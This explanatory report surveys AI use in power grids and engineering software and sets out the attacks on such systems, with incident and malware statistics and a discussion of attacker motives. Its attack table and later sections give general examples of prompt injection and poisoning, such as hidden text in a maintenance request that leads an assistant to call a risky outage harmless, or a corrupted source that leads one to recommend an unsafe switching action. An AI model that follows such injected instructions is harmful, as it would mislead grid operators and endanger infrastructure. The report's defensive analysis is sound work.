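# Attacks on AI systems in power supply and engineering software, and the risk to critical infrastructure

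## Which AI systems are used in power and engineering work, and what counts as an attack on them?

Power companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand and solar output, spot equipment about to fail, help control-room staff and, in a few places, adjust the grid directly. Engineering firms use it to design plants and write the programs that run them. These systems all depend on data, software and network connections that an attacker could tamper with. Some are also closely connected to machinery whose failure can cut off electricity or injure people, which is why governments count the power supply as critical infrastructure, along with water, transport, communications and health care.

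In joint guidance with agencies from five other countries, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, concentrate on three AI techniques. Machine learning systems learn from data how to predict or classify. Large language models are machine learning systems that generate text in response to written requests. AI agents are programs that use such models to make decisions and act on them. Conventional statistical models and fixed control logic, which plants have used for many years and which still do much of the automatic work on a power grid, are outside the guidance's main focus. An attack on this older automation can be just as serious, but it does not count as an attack on AI.

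### From sensor to control room

In a substation, sensors measure the current through a transformer and the temperature of its oil. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that runs a stored program, reads those values and can start a cooling fan or open a breaker without human approval. The readings also go to a control centre, where a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects them with thousands of others.

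There the readings enter the energy management system (EMS), the software a grid operator uses to monitor and control the transmission network. The EMS first calculates the condition of the whole grid from many imperfect measurements, a step called state estimation. It then tests what would happen if a line or a power station failed, and helps set how much each generator should produce. A human operator watches the results on screens and decides what to do. Commands go back down the same path, through SCADA to the controller in the substation, which moves the equipment. A few commands don't go through the operator. For example, automatic generation control adjusts power stations every few seconds to hold the grid's frequency steady.

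Engineers call all of this operational technology (OT), meaning computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, as opposed to office IT. The OT that runs a single industrial process, such as this substation, is an industrial control system (ICS).

The Purdue model is a common way to divide the chain into levels. Sensors and motors are at level 0, PLCs are at level 1, and SCADA and operator screens are at level 2. Level 3 holds site-wide systems such as the historian, a database that archives measurements. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, predictive machine learning typically works at levels 0 to 3, while language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the company's OT.

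Planners and maintenance managers need operating data, so companies copy it from the historian to the office network, which creates a path between that network and the control systems. Another link is the engineering workstation, the computer on which engineers design, program and configure control equipment. It receives design files and software updates from the office side and can rewrite the program inside a PLC. An intruder who controls the workstation can therefore reprogram the PLC directly, without faking a sensor reading or misleading an operator.

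### Four kinds of AI on the chain

**Forecasting and monitoring models** are the most familiar AI systems in power work. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, lists demand forecasting and ranking maintenance work as current uses. Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) uses a solar forecasting tool called Quartz Solar in its control room. NESO's *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain* explains that the tool combines machine learning with satellite images and weather data, updates its forecast every minute and predicts up to 36 hours ahead. Staff use the forecast to decide how much generating capacity to hold in reserve. pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025) described the tool as newly deployed that November and reported that it had halved forecasting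 errors. NESO and Open Climate Fix, the non-profit that developed the tool, estimate that it saves about £30 million a year.

Quartz Solar provides forecasts and does not switch any equipment, but a bad forecast can still do harm because people act on it. In *Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems*, Xie lists a shortage of reserve among the physical consequences of prediction errors. The satellite images and weather data used as inputs come from outside the control chain, so protecting the substations does not protect those feeds.

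*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes models that forecast how much charge the state's batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. The models update every hour, forecasting the next two hours in five-minute steps and the next week in hourly steps. Staff use them to find and analyse problems in the market.

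The difference between advising and acting is clearest in **models that set or recommend control actions**. Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid, must balance generation and consumption to hold the frequency at 50 hertz. When the two differ, it uses control energy, which is extra or reduced output that it buys from power producers. Its Optimizer Autopilot now does this by itself. According to Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, the tool predicts the imbalance, picks the cheapest offers and activates them, while operators keep an overview and regularly check the results. Swissgrid brought it into service between January and May 2025.

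An earlier version only made recommendations, and control-room staff hardly used it, partly because doing so took too much time. Swissgrid brought in interns to raise the usage rate before it automated the step. A tool can go from advising to acting without any change in what it calculates, and a security assessment made when it only advised would no longer describe the risk.

Most grid operators still use AI to advise staff rather than to control the grid. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* describes the GridOptions tool at TenneT, the Dutch and German transmission operator, which gives context and recommendations to a person. At PJM, which runs a large grid in the eastern United States, Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, ruled out autonomous operation of the grid as a topic and called the operator's discretion more important than ever. *Adoption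 of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) also finds the industry cautious about full autonomy, but gives a counterexample from local distribution. Entergy Louisiana's system, which uses smart-meter data, has reportedly prevented 536 outages by automatically rerouting power and isolating faults.

**Language-model assistants and agents** mostly handle documents. Dairyland Power Cooperative, an American utility, launched VoltWrite, a private generative AI platform, in March 2025 and offers it to other rural cooperatives. Stewart and colleagues mention field inspectors who use it through augmented-reality glasses. VoltWrite advises people and does not operate equipment.

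A pilot in California has moved the same technology into the control centre. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) receives many requests to take lines and generators out of service for maintenance, and staff must check each one. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan describe a prototype assistant, OATI Genie, that flags odd requests, works out which transmission paths they affect and suggests next steps. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up relevant records and procedures and a language model then writes an answer based on them, with references. Operators make the final decision. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that the developers also trained the underlying models on CAISO's past outages, internal dictionaries and operating procedures. The tool's answers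 therefore depend on both its training material and the records it looks up.

An agent adds a loop to this, which Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, break into four steps: observe the situation, reason about it, act by calling a tool or issuing a command, and update the memory. Errors can build up from one pass to the next. In power research the tools are often solvers, programs that calculate power flows from the laws of physics. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, argue that the language model should plan and explain while the solver does all the arithmetic, and that a separate check should approve each number before anyone sees it. Their agent for diagnosing overloads and similar violations repaired 17 of 39 test cases. They judge that agents have barely been applied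 to engineering work that requires verified calculation.

Staff sometimes use AI tools that their organisation has not approved or recorded, which is known as shadow AI. For example, a technician might paste a fault log into a public chatbot. A company that does not know about these tools cannot protect them or count attacks on them.

**AI inside engineering software** sits on the engineering workstation. The clearest example is the Eigen Engineering Agent, which Siemens built to work with TIA Portal, its software for programming controllers. Given a task, the agent writes PLC code, lays out operator screens and configures devices. It tests its work against the project's requirements and repeats the steps by itself until the result is ready for an engineer to review and approve. Motion and Mechatronics' *Siemens Takes AI for the Physical World to the Next Level* (2026) dates the agent's general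 availability to 20 April 2026. It also describes a feature from June that reads electrical design files and generates PLC tags, the names that link program variables to real inputs and outputs.

Siemens tried the agent with more than 100 companies in 19 countries. The companies it names build metal-processing plants, vehicle production lines and automation systems, and none is a power company. The agent is still indirectly relevant to electricity, because power plants and substations also use PLCs.

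### What an attacker can do to an AI component

An AI component is a trained model together with the data, software and connections it needs to do its job in a larger system. An attack on AI is one that targets such a component. A taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) gives researchers and companies common terms for these attacks. It treats evasion and poisoning as the main ways to make a predictive model fail, and adds prompt injection and supply chain attacks for generative models. It also covers privacy attacks, which extract information without changing the model's output. The table adds ordinary intrusion, because a model runs on a server like any other program.

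| Attack | What the attacker does | Example from power work |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters a model's inputs while it is in use, so that it gives a wrong output | False weather readings push tomorrow's solar forecast too high |
| Poisoning | Alters the data a model learns from or looks up, so that it later behaves as the attacker wants | Invented meter readings in the archive teach a demand model to expect too little load in the evening |
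| Prompt injection | Places instructions in text that a language model reads, so that it follows them in place of its user's | Hidden text in a maintenance request leads an assistant to rate a risky outage as harmless |
| AI supply chain compromise | Tampers with the data, model files, libraries, cloud services or updates on which the component depends | A corrupted vendor update weakens fault detection at every utility that installs it |
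| Ordinary intrusion into the host | Breaks into the server that runs the model by conventional means | A stolen administrator password lets an intruder overwrite load forecasts |

These categories overlap. A single false reading can be both evasion and poisoning if the company archives it and later trains a model on the archive. Evasion ends when the false input stops, but poisoning persists until someone cleans the data and, where necessary, retrains the model. A doctored manual in an assistant's document store is poisoning if it contains false facts and prompt injection if it contains instructions.

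False data injection, a much-studied attack on power grids, counts as an attack on AI only in some cases. The attacker changes measurements so that the calculated state of the grid is wrong but looks consistent. The classic version targets the state estimator, a mathematical procedure with no trained model, so it is not an attack on AI. If the false measurements feed a trained model, such as a fault detector, the attack is a form of evasion. Much of the research literature moves between the two versions, so readers have to check which kind of program received the false data.

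A supply chain compromise can reach further than the other attacks. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a review from Australia's national science agency, that one compromised supplier can expose many otherwise unconnected organisations. The way utilities acquire AI makes this plausible. Stewart and colleagues observe that large utilities may build their own tools while smaller ones often buy finished products, and that some AI comes built into devices. For instance, the meter maker Itron is adding Nvidia processors and AI software to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices at the edge of the grid.

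Ordinary intrusion is the hardest entry in the table to classify. CISA and ASD's ACSC stress that traditional security risks remain in AI systems, which still need access control, auditing and encryption. An intruder who breaks into a forecasting server to change the forecasts has attacked an AI component, even without knowing anything about machine learning. If criminals encrypt every computer in a building for ransom, including the forecasting server, they have disrupted the AI system without targeting it.

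### Attacks on AI and attacks using AI

Reports on "AI attacks" often conflate attacks on companies that happen to use AI, attacks on AI components, and attacks carried out with AI as a tool. Thapa and colleagues distinguish the last two by whether the attacker uses the AI or targets it. Three short cases illustrate these distinctions, but only one comes from real events, and the company involved found no sign of a break-in.

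In 2026 researchers disclosed two serious flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, in a programming language that runs many websites. NESO stated in a notice at the top of *Innovation in Action* (2026), a page about AI solar forecasting, that it had carried out checks and had no evidence of exploitation affecting its own or its customers' data. A break-in through these flaws would have been an attack on a company that uses AI, and would have counted as an attack on AI only if the intruders had gone on from the web server to the forecasting model or its data.

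Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case of the second kind. A transmission operator uses a vendor's assistant for incident response and maintenance planning, and the assistant draws on manuals, incident tickets and notes about the grid's layout. An adversary corrupts one of those sources, or a model update. During a stressful shift, the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks procedurally correct, and a tired operator accepts it. This is an attack on an AI component, even though the attacker never operates a breaker and an authorised person causes the damage with an authorised command.

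In the third category, attacks using AI, an attacker might have a language model write convincing emails to engineers at a firm that uses no AI, and one engineer gives away a password. Thapa and colleagues expect AI to speed up this sort of social engineering, and the firm could not have prevented the attack by avoiding AI. The categories can also overlap. If the attacker had used the language model to forge a manual for the assistant in the previous case, AI would have been both tool and target, so a careful incident record lists the two separately.

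Many failures involve no attacker. When ERCOT examined odd prices in its real-time market, it traced most of them to wrong input data in the program that dispatches generators, and some such problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. Control room operators may not be able to tell this kind of mistake from deliberate falsification. Telling them apart requires records of a system's inputs and outputs, and one expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or done.

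## How often are these AI systems attacked?

Published figures don't show whether attackers target AI at power companies and engineering firms unusually often. These companies rank fairly high in statistics on industrial malware, but the most detailed figures count malware on industrial computers whether or not those computers run any AI. Surveys ask companies about attacks on their AI, but the headline results combine many industries. Sánchez, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2025) came closer to a count by sector in *A Global Analysis of Cyber Threats to the Energy Sector*, where they searched a public database of AI incidents for energy cases. They found only a few, and none was an attack on AI that helps run a grid or design a plant.

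### Malware on industrial computers

The sector figures come from Kaspersky, a Russian cybersecurity company. Its industrial research team, ICS CERT, reports every quarter on computers that Kaspersky's products protect. It published the report for the third quarter of 2026 on 1 December. The products blocked malicious objects on 19.17% of the industrial computers in the sample, according to CNews' *«Лаборатория Касперского»: количество промышленных киберугроз в мире выросло сразу в шести секторах* (2026).

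That share had barely moved from 19.15% in the previous quarter. But IntelFusions' *Backdoor surge pushes East Asia up industrial malware ranks* (2026) reports that the share for electric power rose by 2.04 percentage points, more than for any other industry. In East Asia, the power sector's share reached 41.82%, 1.8 times the industry's global average. That average must therefore have been about 23%, roughly four points above the figure for all industrial computers.

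Kaspersky attributes much of the rise in East Asia to XRed, a program that gives its operators remote control of a computer and spreads by infecting files. The version involved dates from 2024, and the surge apparently began when users opened infected files already stored on their machines. The jump in the power sector may therefore have little to do with attackers taking a new interest in power companies.

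In 2025 the power sector's share had been less unusual. Kaspersky (2025) put it at 21.3%, and the share for OT engineering and integration, the firms that design and install control systems, at 21.2%. Both were close to the average for all industrial computers, which fell from 21.9% in the first quarter to 20% in the third. Biometric systems, which identify people by features such as fingerprints, had the highest share, at 27.4%. Kaspersky's figures for the second half of 2023, listed in CIO Africa's *Industries That Saw Most Attacks In 2023*, were much higher.

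| Sector | Second half of 2023 (CIO Africa) | 2025 (Kaspersky) |
|---|---|---|
| Building automation | 36.7% | 23.5% |
| Energy / electric power | 34.9% | 21.3% |
| Engineering and integration | 32.7% | 21.2% |
| Oil and gas | 31.2% | 15.8% |
| Manufacturing | 27.2% | 17.3% |

The two columns probably cover periods of different length. The 2023 figures count every computer on which Kaspersky blocked something during six months, while the 2025 figures are in line with the company's quarterly totals. Suppose the share in the power sector was 21.3% in each of two successive quarters. The half-year share would then be between 21.3%, if the same computers were affected both times, and 42.6%, if they were entirely different ones. The 2023 figure of 34.9% is within that range, so the longer period alone could explain the whole fall.

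Comparing quarters with quarters shows a smaller decline. The overall share was 20.1% in the third quarter of 2025 (Kaspersky ICS CERT, *Threat landscape for industrial automation systems Q3 2025*, 2025) and 19.17% a year later. IntelFusions notes that the 2026 figures are lower than in any of the previous four years. Although the overall share fell in the third quarter of 2025, engineering firms and integrators had one of the most notable increases, according to Securelist's *Industrial threats*.

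Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Threat landscape for industrial automation systems Q2 2026* (2026) counts a computer as attacked if a Kaspersky product blocked at least one threat on it during the period. It reports attacked computers as a share of all the computers that sent Kaspersky data. These computers all run Windows, and they include SCADA servers, historians and the workstations of engineers and PLC programmers. The data come only from customers who agreed to share them. The report labels its North American region "Canada", which suggests that American utilities are missing from the sample.

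The measure omits malware that the product fails to recognise, so it does not count successful intrusions. It also does not show whether an attacker chose the victim, because a blocked threat might be an old worm on a USB stick or a website on Kaspersky's blocklist, which includes insecure gaming and entertainment sites. The power sector ranked first in both categories in the second quarter of 2026, with websites blocked on 4.72% of the sector's computers and threats from removable media blocked on 0.43%. Kaspersky ICS CERT interprets a high figure for blocked websites as a sign of weak control over internet access and poor security habits among staff.

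Kaspersky's 2025 release nevertheless presented the sector figures as proof that all critical sectors are prime targets. The company sells the products that do the blocking, and the release recommends several of them. Readers can see from the published method that the figures can't support that conclusion.

Counts of actual incidents are far smaller, and the sectors can rank differently. Kaspersky ICS CERT lists 161 industrial incidents that victims publicly confirmed in the last quarter of 2025. Sánchez and colleagues cite a ranking by the consultancy PwC that put energy 19th out of 25 sectors for ransomware victims in 2023.

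None of these figures counts attacks on AI systems separately. Kaspersky's closest category to engineering software is malware for AutoCAD, a widely used drafting program. Kaspersky products blocked this malware on 0.31% of computers in the second quarter of 2026, with the highest share in construction. The malware exploits a conventional design program, so this figure does not measure attacks on the AI assistants that now run on engineering workstations.

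### From attacked computers to attacked AI

An invented example shows how little we can learn about AI from the malware figures. Suppose the power and manufacturing sectors each have 1,000 computers protected by security software, which blocks malware on 230 of them (23%) in power and 170 (17%) in manufacturing. Each sector also has 100 AI components, of which 40 run on the protected computers and 60 run elsewhere, for example in a vendor's cloud.

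The malware count does not cover the 60 components that run elsewhere. For the other 40, it shows at most that the software blocked something on the same machine. Even if all 40 host computers in the power sector were among the 230, every blocked item could be an ordinary worm unrelated to a model. The count also misses attacks that contain no malware, such as false weather readings or instructions hidden in a maintenance request, so a computer can count as clean while someone manipulates the model on it.

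The number of attacked AI components in each sector could therefore be anything from 0 to 100. Here are two of the many possibilities:

| | Power | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Computers with blocked malware | 230 of 1,000 (23%) | 170 of 1,000 (17%) |
| Attacked AI components, possibility A | 2 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| Attacked AI components, possibility B | 8 of 100 | 2 of 100 |

Both possibilities are consistent with the same malware figures. Under possibility A, attackers target AI systems in manufacturing four times as often as those in the power sector, even though the power sector ranks first for malware.

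The example also assumes that each sector has 100 AI components. In practice, shadow AI makes the total hard to establish, and without that total nobody can calculate an attack rate from a count of attacks.

### What companies report about their own AI

Surveys provide more direct evidence because their questions are about AI. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory company, surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders in North America, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region between March and May 2025. It found that 29% said their organisation had experienced an attack on the infrastructure of its generative AI applications in the previous 12 months, and 32% reported an attack on an AI application through its prompt, the text that the model receives. The survey's highest figure for any kind of attack, 62%, is for deepfakes, which use AI to fake recordings or images of real people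 rather than targeting AI systems.

Gartner's announcement gives no results by industry, and the sample is too small for reliable ones. If one in twenty respondents worked in energy, that would be 15 people, and each answer would shift the sector's result by almost seven percentage points. Gartner sells research and advice to security managers, so it benefits from their concern about new threats. Here, though, it recommended strengthening existing controls and adding specific measures rather than making sweeping changes.

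IBM and the security company Palo Alto Networks found a much higher figure in 2026. Of the 1,000 executives they surveyed, from 20 industries and 17 countries, 61% reported attacks on their organisation's AI models, assets, services or data. The wording is inconsistent in the Chinese edition, IBM's *威胁无形，防御有韧*. One passage describes the 61% as organisations that had suffered an attack in the past 12 months, while others use a word closer to "broken into" and omit both the services and the time limit. A failed attempt would count as an attack but not as a break-in. Some respondents may also have included ordinary data theft, because "data" is a broad term.

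Another figure in the same publication, 67%, refers to attacks using AI. It would be easy to confuse with the 61%.

The gap between IBM's figure and Gartner's may be partly due to who answered. Gartner asked security leaders, whereas 400 of IBM's 1,000 respondents were chief executives or heads of operations, finance or risk, who may know about incidents only second-hand. The two sponsors also have a commercial interest in a high number, and their publication opens by describing the security services they offer together.

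Even if the 61% is accurate, it is a share of organisations, not of AI systems. IBM reports that the average organisation uses 27 AI products. If attackers had targeted only one product at each affected organisation, that would be about 2% of the products in use.

An older academic survey is less alarming. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 people who work with machine learning whether they had ever experienced someone circumventing an AI-based workflow, product or system. They found that evasion and poisoning did occur in practice, but concluded that such incidents were less common than ordinary security problems. They also found no link between respondents' exposure to attacks and their organisation's size, field or length of experience with machine learning.

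That last result is the only direct test of sector differences in these surveys, and it does not support the idea that some industries attract more attacks on AI. The evidence is weak, however, because the researchers planned the sample to detect medium-sized effects and could have missed smaller differences. The largest groups of respondents worked in health care (12.9%) and IT security (10.8%), so probably few worked for power companies.

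The way the researchers recruited respondents could bias the result in either direction. They approached their own contacts and members of online machine-learning communities, and offered no payment. Some people declined because they felt they knew too little or considered the topic irrelevant to their work, so those who took part may have had more experience of attacks than usual. But only 28.7% of respondents said they knew about attacks on machine learning, so others may have experienced one without recognising it. The survey also predates the spread of language-model assistants and did not cover prompt injection.

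### Energy cases in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about harm, or near-harm, involving AI systems. Sánchez and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany used a language model to sort its roughly 800 records into energy-related and other cases. They then listed the six most closely connected to energy.

Two of the six incidents are attacks using AI. Fraudsters imitated a voice to deceive the chief executive of a British energy firm, and a Belgian campaign group made a deepfake of the prime minister calling for climate action. The other four involve no reported attacker. Robots performed poorly at a Tesla factory that assembles batteries, a Nest Labs smoke alarm could accidentally silence genuine warnings, YouTube allegedly recommended climate misinformation, and a water utility's algorithm gave a bill discount to a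 wealthy customer. The researchers acknowledge that some of these have only a loose link to energy. They conclude that AI incidents are less common in the sector than elsewhere, or at least reported less often.

The sorting method probably did not miss many cases. The team tested it on 200 descriptions from another database, where it missed 23 of 100 energy-related incidents. If it missed the same proportion here, there would be about two more cases beyond the six found. The descriptions it missed in the test often lacked explicit details about the energy target, and it could also miss short or vague entries in the AI Incident Database.

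The larger weakness is in the database itself, which collects harms and near-harms, so it may leave out attacks that a filter stops and poisoned models that nobody notices. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that contributors reliably fill in basic fields such as the title and date. But the fields for the affected sector and the attacker's intent are optional and are blank in many entries, so a search by sector can miss relevant cases. The database has grown since the Karlsruhe team used it in early 2025, reaching 1,366 distinct incidents by March 2026.

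Readers can easily confuse attacks on a sector with attacks on its AI. A review by Krawczyk and colleagues at the telecommunications company Orange lists energy among the sectors most affected by cybercrime. The fields it names as most affected by harms involving AI include transport, law enforcement, health and retail, but not energy.

Other collections, such as MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of the methods that attackers use against AI, focus more closely on attacks. Krawczyk and colleagues cite one analysis that counted 500 attacks in a dataset associated with ATLAS, and another that found 89 real-world attack scenarios in ATLAS and the AI Incident Database. The total evidently depends heavily on what researchers count. In the larger analysis, 53.6% of the attacks exploited the model, 35.2% the data and 11.2% the way the system was deployed. This breakdown helps engineers decide what to protect,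 but it can't show whether a forecasting model at a utility is at greater risk than one at a bank.

### Few attacks, or few reports?

The lack of cases in the energy sector could mean that such attacks are rare, or that companies fail to notice or report them. There is evidence for both explanations.

One reason to think attacks on AI systems are rare is that attackers have easier options. Grosse and colleagues found that ordinary security problems were more common than attacks on AI, even among people who work with machine learning every day. Most AI in power companies is also used only to advise staff, so tampering with it is an indirect way to cause damage. Another reason is that attacks on energy companies become public. The Karlsruhe study lists many conventional ones from other databases, including those on Ukraine's power supply in 2015 and 2016. If attackers had repeatedly caused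 blackouts by manipulating AI, some of those cases would probably have become public too.

Quieter attacks may go unnoticed. In IBM's survey, 42% of executives said their organisation did not monitor its AI systems well enough. Deliberate changes to a model's inputs might be as hard to spot as the faulty market data that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, could miss for months. Krawczyk and colleagues also warn that many attacks on AI go unreported. Companies rarely gain from publicising a security failure, and their legal duty to report one varies by country.

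Incidents can be hard to classify even with good data. An antivirus program that uses machine learning is an AI component, and malware that gets past it may be a case of evasion. Sánchez and colleagues tested two such programs on malicious files linked to groups that target energy. The two programs detected about 47% of the files, while other antivirus programs detected about 88%. The test does not show whether the attackers had altered any files to fool the machine learning, so it is unclear how many of the misses were attacks on AI and how many were ordinary errors.

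How much we can infer from the absence of reported attacks depends on how likely an attack is to become public. If 50 separate attacks on AI in the power sector each had a 50% chance of entering a public database, at least one would almost certainly appear there. If each had a 2% chance, there would be a 36% probability that none would appear.

An attack that cut off electricity to a city would probably be discovered, because investigators would look for the cause. One that slightly distorted a demand forecast would be much more likely to go unnoticed. The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence that, up to early 2025, attackers had rarely if ever caused a major outage through a power company's AI. It is very weak evidence about smaller acts of tampering, which could be almost absent or fairly common.

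## Why do attackers choose power companies and engineering firms?

Attackers have at least three reasons to choose these companies, and all three predate today's AI. An outage puts pressure on a government or a business. Much of the equipment is old, and anyone on the internet can reach some of it. An engineering contractor may have access to many clients' plants. The evidence is strongest for exposed equipment and weakest for contractors.

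There is still little evidence on whether a company's own AI makes it a more attractive target. There is better evidence that AI makes attacks cheaper, which affects even companies that use no AI.

### What attackers gain from an outage

According to Sánchez and colleagues, state-backed groups attack energy companies to spy on energy policy and technology or to disrupt a rival's supply as economic warfare. Criminals want money, and some activists want to protest against fossil fuels. In the incident databases the team compared, one or two countries often account for most energy attacks, a higher concentration than for cyberattacks in general. This suggests that some groups specialise in energy, although the databases can only include attacks that someone noticed and traced.

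One entry describes Russian hackers who hit 22 Danish power companies from May 2023, apparently to gain broad access to the country's decentralised grid. Such access can be useful long before anyone causes a blackout. Axios' *The Big One* (2026) reports that hackers linked to the Chinese government have entered critical infrastructure systems in the United States. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency (NSA), told Axios that foreign states know an attack could also bring a response outside cyberspace. Fear of retaliation may explain why intruders keep access without using it. Nakasone also said that a state that had broken in could accidentally cause an outage if it lost control of an AI agent.

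The timing of attacks can also point to a state's motives. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) cites Taiwan's National Security Bureau, which observed that some Chinese cyberattacks on the island's key infrastructure coincided with Chinese military drills. The bureau also counted an average of 2.63 million such attacks a day in 2025, but this figure is less informative than the timing because it probably includes many trivial probes.

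In *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026), Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace says that a small disruption may be enough for a state's purposes, because the public notices when basic services fail. The article also cites a report in *The Telegraph* that Iran-backed hackers had forced a British power plant to shut down for four days. The shutdown did not affect the country's wider electricity supply, and the type of plant and the devices involved remained unknown.

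Extortionists target companies that lose money every hour they are disrupted because such companies may pay quickly, but power companies are not their main victims. Dragos, an industrial security company, tracked 119 ransomware groups targeting industrial organisations in 2025, up from 80 in 2024 (a 49% rise, though Dragos gives 64%). SecurityBrief reports that manufacturing accounted for more than two-thirds of the victims. Energy also ranked low among ransomware victims in 2023. ASIS's *Dark Web Research Illuminates Threats to Energy Companies* describes how some criminals make money from energy companies without causing an outage, by auctioning access to their networks.

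### Old equipment within reach of the internet

Industrial equipment stays in service for a long time and is risky to change. Ghanem (2026), in *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks*, gives the example of a controller that has run a packaging line for fifteen years and restarts once a year, during a planned outage. A security scan can destabilise such a device, and blocking suspicious traffic may halt production. Operators therefore put off changes that would be routine in an office.

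The resulting exposure is an old problem. TechZone360 (2013) reported that two researchers had spent nine months compiling a list of more than 500,000 potential targets visible online. The US Department of Homeland Security narrowed the list to the 7,200 most urgent, all connected to SCADA systems. Many had a login page protected by little more than a default password.

In a more recent count, the security vendor SixMap found 58,862 internet-facing services at 21 large American energy companies, or about 2,800 per company, according to Help Net Security's *Energy companies are blind to thousands of exposed services*. A service here is any program that answers requests over the internet, so the total probably includes many ordinary websites and mail servers. The total shows roughly how much these companies have to keep track of, but not how many power stations an outsider could reach.

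Attacks on American water systems in the summer of 2026 showed how exposed controllers can lead to physical disruption. In late July, intruders affected technology at more than 30 community systems in Minnesota (CBS News, *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*, 2026). Some utilities told residents to boil their water and switched to manual operation (Lyngaas, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*, 2026). By early August, dozens of utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions (Greig, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*, 2026). In some towns, the hackers altered the water pressure.

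Most of the victims were small community systems whose PLCs were connected directly to the internet and had default or weak passwords, according to CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), a Chinese trade article. Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, blamed four or five decades of postponed maintenance and said the attackers had used flaws that had been publicly known for years.

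*Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) examines the attacks in the context of the U.S. war with Iran. Investigators suspected Iran of carrying them out. If they were right, the motive was political. But a foreign government would have little reason to single out one small waterworks, so the attackers probably searched for controllers they could reach and attacked the ones they found. Power companies use the same kinds of controller, so such a search can find them too.

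### Contractors with access to many plants

Engineering firms and system integrators often keep a remote connection to equipment they have installed so they can maintain it. They may also hold each client's drawings, network plans and controller programs. An intruder at one such firm could look for a way into several plants and use the drawings to help work out what each controller does.

The best evidence about these connections is *Defending an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, an August 2026 warning from five American agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA). The agencies note that integrators and service providers may have remote access to a client's PLCs. The owner may not realise that this leaves the equipment exposed.

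Brian Proctor, an industrial security specialist, told Greig the agencies had acknowledged that most PLC users do not know about their exposure because an outside vendor introduced it. The agencies wrote only that owners "may not realize" it, and gave no figure.

Dragos observed attackers targeting misconfigured engineering workstations, among other targets. Companies can miss the significance of such a break-in. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* explains that they often class an incident as an office IT problem because the affected computer runs Windows, even if it also runs SCADA or engineering software.

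An attacker could plausibly choose an engineering firm to obtain its clients' drawings, because they would save much of the work of understanding a plant. But none of this evidence shows that any attacker chose a firm for that reason.

### What a company's own AI adds

AI could make a company more attractive to attackers in several ways, first by adding **new connections**. A forecasting model or maintenance assistant may need another data link between the control systems and the office network. A comment on Dragos's annual review in ProcessOnline's *OT cyber adversaries increasing real-world impact* predicts that AI will create far larger blind spots at companies that already struggle to monitor their systems. The comment cites no intruder who picked a utility because of such a connection.

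Attackers have been observed stealing **stored credentials**, including the secret keys that software usually needs to use an outside AI model. These keys work like passwords. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes a server on which an attacker had collected keys for AI providers, along with credentials for cloud services, payment platforms and databases. The server's logs indicated more than 900 successful break-ins. However, the attacker could scan millions of internet-facing systems and took whatever they contained. Nothing suggests that the attacker chose targets for their AI keys or singled out energy companies.

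**Concentrated operational data** may attract attackers. An assistant like the one in California's outage-planning pilot brings together records that a spy would otherwise have to gather from several systems. There is no public case of someone stealing such a collection from a grid operator's AI, so this motive is also an inference.

Attackers could also misuse an **AI agent with access to other software**. In Axios' *Cybersecurity's dual AI reality* (2025), a threat researcher at Palo Alto Networks predicts that hackers will break into organisations and then launch attacks through the victims' own agents. MODA, Taiwan's digital ministry, warns that hackers may not need to break in, because prompt injection through a web page could be enough. These warnings concern organisations in general and do not describe an attack on a power company.

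### How AI makes attacks cheaper

Attacking industrial equipment used to take specialised preparation. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that attackers might first have had to obtain a device or work through its technical manuals. A language model can now summarise the manuals, help write the code and compose a convincing email about a firmware update. Ghanem argues that AI speeds up familiar stages of an attack without creating new kinds of attack, and that reconnaissance that once took weeks now takes an afternoon. That estimate does not come from the paper's own experiment, a simulation comparing ways of defending a factory against the same attack.

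The time needed to prepare an attack affects which targets attackers choose. Suppose a specialist needs 20 working days to prepare an attack on one plant. In a year of 240 working days, the specialist can attack 12 plants and will probably choose the most valuable ones. If AI cuts the preparation to two days, the same person can attack 120 plants, which may include one run by a small rural utility.

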